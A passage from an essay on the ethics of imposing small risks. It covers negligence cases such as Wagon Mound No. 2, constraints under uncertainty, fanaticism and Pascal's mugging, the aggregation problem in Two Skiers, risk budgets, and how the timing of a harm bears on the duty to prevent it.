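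In *Six and out?*, a history of the case, Lunney (2003) notes that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance, and considers this important context for the judges' decision. Inferring an exact threshold from the result would be unwise.

### Oil in Sydney Harbour

The fire behind *Wagon Mound No. 2* was also very unlikely, but it was much easier to guard against. In October 1951, engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the work, then resumed it when others assured him it was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it.

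The owners of the damaged ships sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. An earlier claim by the wharf's owners had failed because the evidence suggested that the engineers could not have known the oil would burn on water. This time the trial judge found that the engineers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. He concluded that the risk was too remote for the company to be negligent.

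The Privy Council in London, which heard the final appeal, disagreed. Reid, who delivered its judgment, said that a reasonable man would neglect a small but real risk only if he had a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The cricket case had not given people general permission to ignore small risks. The engineers had no valid reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted the company's money. A properly alert engineer would have known that there was some real risk of fire and would not have neglected it when it was so easy to prevent.

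In Hand's terms, *B* was zero or less, since stopping the spill would have saved oil. The threshold *B*/*L* was therefore zero or less, and any probability of fire above zero would have been enough. Reid, however, excluded possibilities so far-fetched that a reasonable man would brush them aside, and weighed costs only for the remaining risks. He also treated the value of the activity as relevant, remarking that the club would have lost if playing cricket there had been unlawful. He put no price on injuries, and his description of the reasonable man as "careful of the safety of his neighbour" allows safety to be given more weight than an equal sum of money.

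The barge's owner, the cricket club and the company that chartered the *Wagon Mound* each had charge of the thing that sank or did the damage. The formula does not specify who must bear the burden *B*. Applied to everyone, it would require any stranger with $8,000 to spare to repair the walkway if the owner refused, and then to look for another that needed repair.

Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* notes that many who believe in rights hold that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to aid them. One way to build this into the formula is to let strangers give extra weight to their own costs. If a stranger may count each dollar he spends as ten, his threshold is 80,000/10,000,000, or 1 in 125, and the crack gives him no duty to act. Ten is only an illustration, and it is as hard to justify as any other cutoff. But the formula needs some such weight if the caretaker is to owe the residents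 more than a passer-by does.

### Whether the calculation wrongs the person at risk

A resident might object that the caretaker should not compare her life with a repair bill. Helmreich and Pritchard develop a version of this objection in *Against the Odds*. They argue that taking due care of people involves making some effort not to harm them, and that balancing costs and benefits well is no substitute for that effort.

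In one of Helmreich and Pritchard's examples, a bus company called Breakout uses brakes that fail in very rare weather, affecting at most one ride in 10,000. Safer brakes would cut its profits nearly in half, so Hand's formula does not require them. Breakout then buys a car service, discovers that occasional bus crashes lead customers to switch to the safer cars, and keeps the old brakes because it wants the crashes. Another company, Flakeout, has the same brakes and a team of researchers who think they can replace them at no cost, but its board refuses to listen to them. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that both companies meet the formula's standard while taking no care.

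Flakeout is a doubtful case, because giving the researchers a hearing would itself be an easy precaution, and the formula would probably require it. Breakout is more troubling, but its passengers face the same danger as those of a well-meaning company with the same brakes and costs. So defenders of the formula can condemn Breakout's motive without concluding that it should have spent more. Helmreich and Pritchard consider this reply and compare the company with a sadist who becomes a dentist and enjoys inflicting pain that the treatment requires anyway.

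Helmreich and Pritchard's strongest example is a surgeon who takes a pill that prevents all fatigue and inattention but makes her black out for about two seconds a week. Her patients suffer less harm overall, yet Helmreich and Pritchard think she would plainly be negligent if she blacked out during an operation and injured someone. They also cite an American court which held that a captain should have turned back to search for a missing seaman, even though there was no reasonable way to save him. In their view, the duty of care is at least partly a duty to try.

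The captain's case counts against the formula only if the chance of finding the man was negligible. If turning back cost $10,000, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving him would have been enough. The surgeon's case is harder, but a patient choosing between two surgeons beforehand would be safer with the one who takes the pill.

The best reply to the resident appeals to the same idea. When residents share the risk and the cost of the repair equally, the formula selects the option that each would choose for herself. Suppose a hundred residents each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, which counts as an expected loss of $100. If the repair cost each of them $80, they should want it. If it cost $12,000 in total, each would pay $120 to remove a loss of $100, and could reasonably refuse.

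The reply is weaker if the owner saves the money and the residents bear the danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The arrangement would fail this test if the owner simply kept the savings, but it might pass if the residents paid low rents.

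Even a fair system leaves someone worse off if the walkway falls. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about how much this matters. Some judge a rule by each person's prospects beforehand, and they can accept the residents' bargain. Others judge it by what happens to people, and they must justify it to a resident who died so that each of her neighbours could save a small sum. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that how much effort people owe depends on the burdens and benefits, and that a driver need not drive at 10 miles per hour. Their argument gives the caretaker a reason to keep looking for cheaper ways to protect the residents, but it does not set a different threshold.

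### Constraints on a sliding scale

Lazar thinks that people who accept constraints, as he does, can still use utilities and probabilities. A sliding scale looks unsuitable for them because they deny that enough benefit can always justify killing someone. But a utility, in Lazar's sense, is only a number that represents how strongly reasons support an outcome. The description of an outcome can include who did what, so killing a person can have a much lower utility than letting someone die.

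However, Lazar finds some of the usual arguments for multiplying utilities by probabilities unconvincing. He rejects the argument that the practice produces the most utility in the long run, because a constraint forbids some acts even when they would lead to better results. He finds little more promise in the argument that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if maximising expected utility.

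Another argument, by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, starts from the premise that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it raises a chance from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. The argument does not depend on long-run results, but anyone who believes in a fixed threshold must reject its premise, because they think the hundredth that crosses the threshold matters more than the rest.

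The encyclopedia entry describes a way to combine a constraint with a sliding scale, and credits it to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and to Black (2020). The trick is to set a limit on how much good consequences can count. Suppose that saving lives is worth more as the number of lives grows, but never more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Nobody may then kill an innocent person for certain, however many lives it would save. A risk of killing is different. If the lives saved are worth *u* and the probability of killing someone is *p*, the act is permissible when:

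*u* > 1,000 × *p*

Since *u* cannot exceed 100, good consequences can never outweigh a risk above 10%. Below that level, the acceptable risk depends on how much good the act will do.

Lazar's example of a controlled burn shows how this would work. Firefighters sometimes burn vegetation to reduce the danger of a larger fire, but a change in the weather can turn the burn into the disaster they wanted to prevent. Suppose a burn will protect a town but might spread and kill a walker. Protecting the town counts 60 in favor of the burn. A 4% chance of killing the walker counts 40 against it, so the firefighters may go ahead. If a new forecast raises the chance to 8%, the risk counts 80 against the burn, and they are no longer permitted to go ahead.

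Someone using the model can treat different constraints as more or less strict by changing the penalty. With a penalty of 2,000, the highest acceptable risk would be 5%. But the reason for choosing one penalty over another is no clearer than it is for probability cutoffs. The limit on good consequences is also hard to defend, because saving a third person does not seem to matter less when one has already saved two others.

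Sergio Tenenbaum denies that people can handle constraints by multiplying them by probabilities. The encyclopedia entry, which lists him among the sceptics, gives one reason for such doubts. In standard expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome does not depend on how likely it was. If a man throws bricks off a roof without looking and by luck they miss everyone below, the theory treats the outcome as if the street had been empty and nobody could have been hurt. But many people who accept constraints would say that he wronged the people below by treating their lives with contempt. The wrong lies partly in the risk, so a list of possible results and their probabilities leaves something out.

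One could include recklessness in the description of the outcome and give it a negative utility, but that utility would then depend on how probable the harm was, which the standard theory does not allow. The objection is serious for the theory as an account of why risks are wrong, but less damaging to the sliding scale as a guide to which risks are wrong. Critics who think that recklessness wrongs people still have to say which acts are reckless, and an obvious first step is to compare the size of the danger with the burden of avoiding it.

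### When no probability is small enough

The threshold *B*/*L* shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. The stranger who demanded a wallet by threatening nuclear war exploited this. If the wallet is worth $100 and the war would kill five billion people, each counted at $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 500 trillion. A man who considers the threat even slightly more likely than that must hand over his wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

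The man escapes if his belief in the threat shrinks at least as fast as its size grows, so that a threat to kill ten times as many people is at most a tenth as credible. This seems sensible for threats by strangers, but it does not help with a danger whose size and probability come from good evidence. It also leaves in place the general principle that, for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, some larger benefit is better to pursue at that probability. The encyclopedia entry defines fanaticism this way, and a matching principle applies to harms. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad things can be has to accept both principles.

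Acting on a small probability is not in itself fanatical. *The case for strong longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, compares efforts to protect the distant future to wearing a seatbelt on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a 1-in-a-million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, replies that the comparison is poor because seatbelts cost almost nothing. The sliding scale supports this reply. If a death is counted as a $10 million loss, the expected loss from the drive is about $10, which is more than the cost of fastening a belt.

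### Beckstead and Thomas's chain of trades

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that it is surprisingly difficult to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose a rescuer can certainly save ten people, but may switch to a plan that has a 99% chance of success and would save a thousand times as many. Switching looks clearly better. She may then switch again and again on the same terms, each time multiplying her chance of success by 0.99 and the number she would save by 1,000. After 1,000 switches, her chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million. Although every switch seemed right, she has given up ten certain lives for almost no chance of saving anyone.

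If she does not want to end up there, she must refuse one of the exchanges or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Each way out has a price:

- **A limit on value.** Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100, as in the model of constraints, and that saving a billion people is worth 99.5. Saving them with probability *p* is then worth 99.5 × *p*. Saving any larger number with probability 0.99 × *p* is worth less than 99 × *p*. The rescuer must refuse to give up a hundredth of her chance of success, even to save every other person who will ever live. Near the lower limit, where things are already almost as bad as they can count, the theory recommends wild gambles instead.
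- **A cutoff on probability.** If the rescuer ignores chances below 1 in a million, she must prefer a chance just above that of saving ten people to a chance just below it of saving everyone. More complicated versions of the rule let other people offer her a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leave her certainly worse off.
- **Denying that improvements add up.** She can hold that every exchange is an improvement and that the last plan is still worse than the first. Having reached the last plan, she would then want to return to the first and start again, so no plan would ever satisfy her.

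*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends the cutoff, arguing that the rescuer should ignore the probability lost in one exchange but keep a running total, and count the loss once the total is large enough to matter. She should also give probabilities gradually less weight as they approach the cutoff, so that nothing changes suddenly there. She should stop making exchanges when the next one would bring her chance of success below the cutoff.

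Keeping a total is an improvement, but reducing the weight gradually helps less than it appears to. A chance below the cutoff still gets no weight, and she must still refuse a final exchange that offers an unlimited gain for a tiny loss of probability. The essay accepts this result as a consequence of treating very small chances as worthless. It also concedes that its rule fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the one before.

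### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) responds to these difficulties by accepting fanaticism. He argues that anyone who rejects it must accept one of two results. Either their choice between two gambles will sometimes reverse when all the stakes grow in the same proportion, or minute differences in probability will sometimes outweigh enormous differences in value. The rescuer who refuses to give up a hundredth of her chance of success illustrates the second result.

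He also bases another argument on people whom a choice does not affect. It seems that a rescuer deciding between two ways of helping a village should not need to know how many people live happily on the other side of the world. But if total value has a limit, each further life adds less as the total grows, so the number of happy people elsewhere can change which gamble she should take in the village.

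The encyclopedia entry gives a simpler argument, adapted from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose that a million people have a fatal disease. One treatment will certainly save one of them, chosen at random. Another has a 1-in-a-million chance of saving all of them, and would give each a slightly longer life than the first treatment would. Each patient has the same 1-in-a-million chance of survival under either treatment, so every patient has a reason to prefer the second. Yet choosing it means giving up the certainty of saving someone and accepting a 999,999-in-a-million chance of saving nobody.

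This argument is powerful because it assumes only that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects, that it does not matter which person receives a benefit, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It does not start from a formula about expected value. It proves less than full fanaticism, though, because someone who cares about average welfare, and thinks there is a limit to how well any one life can go, can accept the conclusion without giving unlimited weight to tiny probabilities.

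There are also strong arguments against fanaticism. A fanatic must sometimes prefer a gamble to all of its possible results. The St. Petersburg game is an example if the prizes are lives saved, because its expected value is infinite but each prize is finite. Whatever prize she wins, the fanatic would give it up to play again. She may therefore sacrifice something to avoid learning the result, and can make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off. Each side can thus accuse the other of breaking basic rules of rational choice, and both theories have serious problems.

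These arguments are about which option is better, which does not settle whether anyone has a duty to choose it. Lazar points out that people need not always do what is best. Someone with the last ticket to a play may keep it, even if a friend would enjoy the play somewhat more. Likewise, one could agree with Wilkinson that the long-odds gamble is better and still deny that anyone has a duty to give up much for it. But a limit on sacrifice does not excuse the man with the wallet, because the stranger asks for so little.

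Reid's floor does protect him, because a reasonable man would brush the threat aside as far-fetched, however many victims it involved. But like any cutoff on probability, the floor also excuses him from taking a free precaution.

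## Whether small risks should be added together

The caretaker's walkway has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone within the year. Suppose a firm owns 1,000 walkways with the same crack and the same risk. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them kills anyone is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The firm therefore faces about a 63% chance of at least one fatal collapse, although none of its walkways is more dangerous than the caretaker's.

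Whether this risk is above a threshold depends on the unit to which the threshold applies:

| Unit | Chance of a death |
|---|---|
| one walkway for one day | about 1 in 365,000 |
| one resident for the year, if 100 residents share each walkway's risk equally | 1 in 100,000 |
| one walkway for the year | 1 in 1,000 |
| the firm's 1,000 walkways for the year | 63 in 100 |

With a threshold of 1 in 100, there is a duty to act only if the risk is added up across the whole firm. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the risk from one walkway over one year is enough to create a duty, but the risk to one resident or over one day is not.

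Regulators measure risk over different periods. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports the same two numbers for the clean-up of American waste sites, but for the most exposed person's whole lifetime. Someone who faced a 1-in-10,000 risk every year for seventy years would have a total risk of about 0.7%, seventy times the upper figure for waste sites.

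### Parfit on small chances

The firm's manager might consider the walkways one at a time and dismiss each risk as tiny. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) treats this kind of reasoning as a mistake in moral mathematics. Parfit allowed that people can usually ignore a very small chance. But they should not ignore it when their act could affect a very large number of people, or when they will take the chance a very large number of times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small chance.

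His example of large stakes comes from an earlier letter in *Correspondence* (Parfit 1981). Someone who runs a one-in-a-million risk of causing one death may be right to ignore it. Few people would say the same of a nuclear engineer who runs a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. The engineer's expected harm is one death, a million times greater than in the first case. Parfit used this point to defend voting, since one vote is very unlikely to decide an election but the result affects a whole country.

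Repetition is the more convincing half of the argument. If people take a one-in-a-million risk a million times, there is a 63% chance that the harm will happen at least once. If the engineer takes his risk only once, almost certainly nobody will die, and someone worried about fanaticism could still object to letting such a small probability decide the matter. The firm's manager can't make that objection, because the firm's risk is repeated.

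Parfit's remedy is to give each chance its proper weight, however small. If the manager uses expected harm, considering the walkways singly or together leads to the same decision. One walkway has an expected harm of $10,000 and costs $8,000 to repair. Together, they have an expected harm of $10 million and cost $8 million to repair. The firm should repair them all, for the same reason that the caretaker should repair his.

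The book also claimed that people must consider the effects of what they do together, as well as the effects of their individual acts. Parfit withdrew this claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). The withdrawal does not affect the argument about small chances, because in that argument each act has its own chance of doing harm. If a thousand unconnected caretakers each had one cracked walkway, each could see that he should repair his own without considering the others.

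Adding up small risks has led to the conclusion, which many people reject, that enough moderate headaches are worse than a death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares one death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people who each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. The risks seem worse than the single death, since they kill five people on average. The headaches seem worse than the risks, since people with headaches willingly accept the small risk of driving to buy medicine. It follows that the headaches are also worse than the death.

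*Quantifying Harm* objects that Norcross tells different stories about the same risk. People treat the danger of driving as almost zero because they are used to it, and exaggerate the danger in his other story, in which a poisonous gas is released over a city. This explains why people's judgements about the two stories conflict, but not which judgement is wrong. The stories also differ morally, because the drivers choose a risk for their own benefit and the city's residents do not.

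### Two Skiers

A fixed limit on probability does not add up as neatly as expected harm. The standard example, Two Skiers, comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. (Michael Smith is not the Smith who proposed the theory of normic risk.)

Two skiers are going down a mountain by different paths. Each will start an avalanche that kills ten people, a different ten in each case, unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes that he ought to kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but that he must never kill one who is innocently unaware of the danger. He can't tell which kind of skier he is looking at. Suppose that he may shoot only if the risk of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and that each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. He might reason as follows:

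1. The skier on the left has a 4% chance of being innocent. This is below the limit and ten lives are at stake, so I may shoot him.
2. The same is true of the skier on the right, so I may shoot him too.
3. If I shoot both, the chance that neither is innocent is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.2%. The chance that I kill at least one innocent person is therefore about 7.8%. This is above the limit, so I may not shoot both.

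He may shoot either skier, yet he may not shoot both. This is the agglomeration problem: risks that are acceptable one by one can be unacceptable together. Changing the limit does not help. If each skier has a probability *p* of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*², which is greater than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. So for any limit between 0 and 1, some value of *p* is below the limit while 2*p* − *p*² is above it. Huemer had already ruled out limits of 0 and 1, so the problem affects the only option he left to the absolutist.

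If the marksman judges each shot by itself and ignores the combined figure, the limit allows him to take both shots. But suppose he has only one bullet and is skilled enough to kill both skiers with it. That single shot carries a 7.8% risk, which the limit forbids. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, it is hard to believe that he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

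A duty to act has the same problem in reverse. In a second version of Huemer's charity example, the donor has $20,000 and could support two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which great art takes priority, so each gift of $10,000, judged on its own, is a mistake. But the chance that at least one of them will produce a masterpiece is above the threshold, so the donor must support both.

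The caretaker would be in the same position if his threshold were 1 in 1,000 and he had two walkways, each with a risk of 0.8 in 1,000. He would have no duty to repair either walkway considered alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6 in 1,000, so he would have a duty to repair both.

### A limit for each potential victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the marksman may shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two. In their view, constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk of violating each person's rights. Each skier can complain only about the 4% chance that he himself is innocent, which is below the limit.

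This reply also explains how criminal justice can be acceptable. A court system that convicts many people is almost certain to punish somebody who is innocent, but it may expose each innocent person to only a small risk of punishment. The system can therefore stay within a limit on each person's risk even though its total risk is close to 100%.

Huemer argues that the reply makes it too easy to justify harm by spreading the risk. Suppose that the limit is 10%, and that a soldier in a just war can end it in one of three ways, all of which would save many more lives than they cost:

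- **Shoot the enemy leader's brother.** There is a 10.1% chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant.
- **Bomb a building that contains 500 people.** There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
- **Destroy a city chosen at random.** There are ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

Shooting the brother seems the least objectionable and destroying a city by far the worst. But the brother's risk is above the limit, while each city dweller's risk is only 10%. Under this limit, a soldier who had to choose between the two would have to destroy the city, even though that is certain to kill a million innocent people. Huemer's objection is decisive against a limit based only on the risk to the most endangered person. Someone could still count a high risk to one person as an additional reason against an act and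 weigh it against the number of people in danger.

The problem also arises when several risks fall on one person. Suppose a court is considering two unrelated charges against the same man, each with a 4% chance that he is innocent. Each conviction is below a 5% limit, but if the court convicts him of both, there is a 7.8% chance that it punishes him for something he did not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Huemer and to Jackson and Smith's *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer than those in which the risks fall on different people. Still, they show that a limit for each person only makes the agglomeration problem less common.

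A limit for each person has a clear advantage in a duty to prevent harm, because it takes into account everything that endangers the same resident. The walkway, a worn stair and bad wiring might each pose too small a risk to require action, even though their combined risk is large enough. But a limit for each person excuses people from dealing with dangers spread over a large population. The firm's walkways serve 100,000 residents, each with a 1-in-100,000 risk. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for each resident, the firm would have no duty to repair anything, even though at least one resident will probably die.

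### Risk budgets

Another reply accepts that the marksman may shoot either skier but not both. Kirkpatrick (2017) defends this kind of result in a related debate in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*. Tom Dougherty had argued that two common beliefs are inconsistent. The first is that one must save a life rather than give small benefits to many people. The second is that one may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that person a small benefit. If each such risk is permissible, it seems that one could keep imposing them until somebody almost certainly died.

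Kirkpatrick answers that even if each act is permissible, doing them all may not be. For example, if firing a gun at one person has a 1-in-4 chance of causing serious harm, firing at two people almost doubles that chance. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open what the shooter should do after the first shot.

He could decide using a risk budget, which limits the total risk a person may take across a series of choices. With a budget of 5%, he may shoot one skier, which uses 4%, but not the other, because a second shot would bring the total to 7.8%.

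Someone has to decide how long a risk budget lasts. If the marksman gets a new one every year, he may shoot one skier on 31 December and the other on 1 January. If it has to last his whole life, a risk he took at twenty could prevent him from rescuing ten people at sixty. Under both rules, what he may do depends on something unrelated to the skiers. Risks also accumulate under annual budgets, so an organisation that takes a 5% risk of causing a death every year has about a 40% chance of causing at least one in ten years.

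If small risks are added together, a large institution would soon reach its limit on total risk. Huemer considers courts that convict people only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. With a 5% limit, that is 1 in 20,000, which is extremely cautious. Yet after a little over 1,000 convictions, the courts would have to stop convicting people or insist on near certainty. Giving each jury its own limit leads to a different absurdity. One jury might be able to convict with a 95% probability of guilt, while another needed 99% because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. Even members of the same jury might need different standards of proof, depending on how often they had served before.

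The marksman's past luck creates a further problem. Suppose he shoots one skier and then finds proof that the man was a murderer. If his budget includes every risk he took, the 4% still counts against it, and he must let the other skier kill ten people, even though a colleague who has just arrived with an unused budget may shoot.

If the budget instead follows the evidence, proof that the dead man was not innocent removes the 4% from the marksman's total. But proof that the man was innocent would raise the total to 100%, and the marksman's bad luck would bar him from ever taking such a risk again, however many lives depended on it. A budget that records past risks would keep counting the 4% against him even after proof that the danger came to nothing.

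Past luck matters less for a duty to prevent harm. If the caretaker ignored a worn stair last year and nobody fell before it was demolished, that danger is over. A prevention budget can therefore include only dangers that people can still remove.

Even so, adding each owner's risks together gives strange results. Suppose that no owner may leave more than a 1% annual risk of a death in place. The firm can leave ten cracked walkways alone, with a total risk just under 1%, but must repair the other 990. An owner with only one cracked walkway need not repair it. A resident's safety would then depend on how many buildings her landlord owned and, if the landlord were a large firm, on whether her walkway was among the ten left unrepaired. The firm could escape the duty by splitting into 100 companies with ten walkways each, much as the caretaker could keep his risk from counting by dividing it among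 twenty brackets. And once an owner had reached the 1% limit, he would have to repair the next crack even if the work cost $8 million.

A risk budget can still help an organisation plan. The firm might decide how much danger it will tolerate in a year and then spend its money where each dollar removes the most risk. But it can revise the plan when a repair turns out to be very cheap or very expensive, so it does not need to treat the budget as the limit of what it owes its residents.

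### Tarsney's separate choices

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle of rational choice and then solve the skiers' case without adding the risks. The principle uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. The tails ticket therefore dominates, although the heads ticket turns out better half the time. Tarsney argues that nobody ever has a good reason to choose a dominated option.

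He applies this to a man who has tickets for a game but may have promised his friend Petunia to help paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. As an absolutist, he counts a kept promise as better than any number on this scale and a broken one as worse. If there is a 50% chance that he made the promise, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Chance of a value of at least 5 | Chance of at least 20 | Chance of keeping a promise |
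|---|---|---|---|
| paint the house | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| go to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he must paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%. It can be lower if he is also unsure how much he will enjoy himself. If there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose, which would make the game worth −10, the threshold falls to 40%.

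This is progress on Nozick's question because the number follows from an argument, but it is far too high for serious harms. Tarsney admits that a judge should not feel free to punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and he allows for stricter principles alongside his own. If the simple version were applied to an absolute duty to save lives, the caretaker would have to repair the walkway only if a fatal collapse was at least as likely as not.

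Tarsney's solution to Two Skiers applies wherever the threshold is set. He proposes that only individual choices have a value of their own, and that a combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. The marksman may therefore shoot both skiers. Tarsney thinks this fits the way absolutists already reason, since they hold that a person must not lie even to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later.

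Tarsney gives the same answer if one bullet would kill both skiers, because the marksman can still decide separately whether each skier lives. He compares the case to a machine with four buttons: one sends a friend a white lie, one steals $1,000 for charity, one does both and one does neither. Someone who presses the button for both makes two moral choices with one movement.

But suppose the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither. He now has one choice, with a 7.8% risk, so he must not shoot. He may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have killed them separately, which Tarsney acknowledges is very counterintuitive. Similarly, with a threshold of 1%, the firm could ignore all 1,000 cracks if it was able to repair them one at a time, but it would have to pay for the repairs if its only contractor insisted on repairing all of them or none.

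Tarsney defends his view by arguing that an absolutist has to accept something implausible at some step. He assumes that a woman may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do the same on separate occasions. It then seems that the woman may do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect. Surely she may also press the master button if the separate buttons do not exist.

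By now the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is about 99.996%. It seems to make little difference if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, or if she knows their names. But in that case she knowingly kills ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists forbid.

Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object when the separate buttons disappear. If the absolutist objected earlier, when one woman replaces the thousand people, it would follow that the woman could lose a permission by using up what he calls her lifetime "moral risk budget". The argument against absolute constraints is powerful because no step seems important enough to make a permissible act forbidden. Someone who weighs expected harm can accept the conclusion, but must give up the belief that killing innocent people is always wrong.

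### When one precaution covers many risks

Weighing expected harm doesn't prevent the agglomeration problem in the model that combines a constraint with a limit on how much good consequences can count. In the earlier example, protecting a town counted 60 in favour of a controlled burn, and a 4% risk of killing a walker counted 40 against it. Suppose firefighters are considering three such burns, each protecting a different town and endangering a different walker. They may carry out each burn when they consider it alone, but not all three when they consider them together, because the risks then count 120 against the burns and the benefits can count for at most 100.

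In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that almost all absolutist theories can deal with risk by adopting some version of expected value theory. The verdict on the burns depends on the version. If the benefits added up without limit, they would total 180, and the firefighters could go ahead with all three burns.

Adding up the probability that someone will die can also be misleading, because it leaves out how many people will die. Suppose a rival firm also has 1,000 walkways, but all of them contain steel from the same batch. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the steel is faulty, in which case every walkway will collapse and kill one person. The rival has only a 0.1% chance of causing any deaths, compared with 63% for the original firm, but the expected number of deaths is one for both. If a firm had to act only when its total chance of causing any deaths reached 1%, the rival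 could ignore a danger that might kill 1,000 people.

The cost of reducing a risk, unlike the expected harm from it, depends on how many other risks the same precaution reduces. Suppose that a $500,000 study would show owners how to halve the danger of this kind of crack at no further cost. The study would remove only $5,000 of expected harm for the caretaker, so he has no duty to pay for it. It would remove $5 million for the firm, so the firm does have a duty to pay. When deciding whether there is a duty to take a precaution, it therefore makes sense to add together all the risks it would reduce. If the firm split into 100 companies, the study would be too expensive for any one of them, but they could share the cost for $5,000 each.

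## What the timing of a harm changes

A walkway could collapse while its owners wait for the results of a study. Whether they may wait depends partly on when the harm would come. People often treat an immediate danger as a stronger reason to act than a distant one, but a danger can seem pressing either because the harm would occur soon or because it will soon be too late to prevent it.

Suppose a man has swallowed a slow poison that will kill him in ten years, and the only antidote must be taken today. A doctor who put off giving it to him because his death is far off would miss the last chance to prevent it, and so would let him die.

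Immediacy is how soon a harm will occur. The deadline is the moment when the last chance to prevent it passes. They vary as follows:

| Case | Time until the harm | Time until the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| a child drowning in a pond | minutes | minutes |
| the slow poison | ten years | today |
| a worn stair in a house that will stand empty until spring | months | months |
| a climber who has already fallen | seconds | already past |

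The deadline for preventing a harm can never come after the harm. If a harm is near and somebody can still prevent it, the deadline must be near too, which is probably why people confuse the two. But the deadline can be near even when the harm is far off.

A duty can also exist long before its deadline. Holly Smith (1976) points out in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* that it can be true now that a person ought to do something later. She adds that standard moral theories are vague about when people have such obligations. If the owner of the empty house has promised to let a family move in next spring, he already has a duty to mend the stair by then, although he need not start today. He should also avoid spending the money he will need for the work.

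### Certainty and the last chance

A near harm might deserve priority for several reasons. One way to test each reason is to keep the feature it relies on fixed, change only the date of the harm, and see whether the date still matters.

Near harms are often more certain than distant ones. If a building is due to collapse in ten years, the residents may move out or the owner may pull it down first. If there is a 5% chance each year that something like this removes the danger, the chance that the danger still exists after ten years is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. This is a good reason to give the collapse less weight, but the reduction belongs in the estimate of probability. Reducing the weight again because ten years is a long time would count the same thing twice. Distant harms can also be the more certain ones. The slow poison is certain to kill, while a gas leak tonight might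 have only a 1% chance of killing anyone, so if certainty is the reason for giving priority, the poisoned man should get it even though he has ten years left.

A near harm may also leave only one chance to act. The urgency then comes from how little time is left to prevent the harm, not from how soon it will happen. A nurse might have two poisoned patients, a man who will die tonight but whose antidote will work at any time before then, and a woman who will die in ten years unless she gets her antidote within the next hour. The nurse can save both if she treats the woman first, but only one if she starts with the man.

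If she had time for only one of them, she might choose the man who will die tonight, because his loss would be ten years of life greater than the woman's. If the man were very old and would live only a few more months with the antidote, the same reasoning would favour the woman.

People seldom know exactly when a deadline will pass, so they have a reason to act early. If there is a 1-in-10 chance that the pharmacy will sell its last dose of an antidote overnight, waiting until morning exposes the patient to a 1-in-10 chance of death, even if the poison would take years to kill him.

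### Inspect first or repair now

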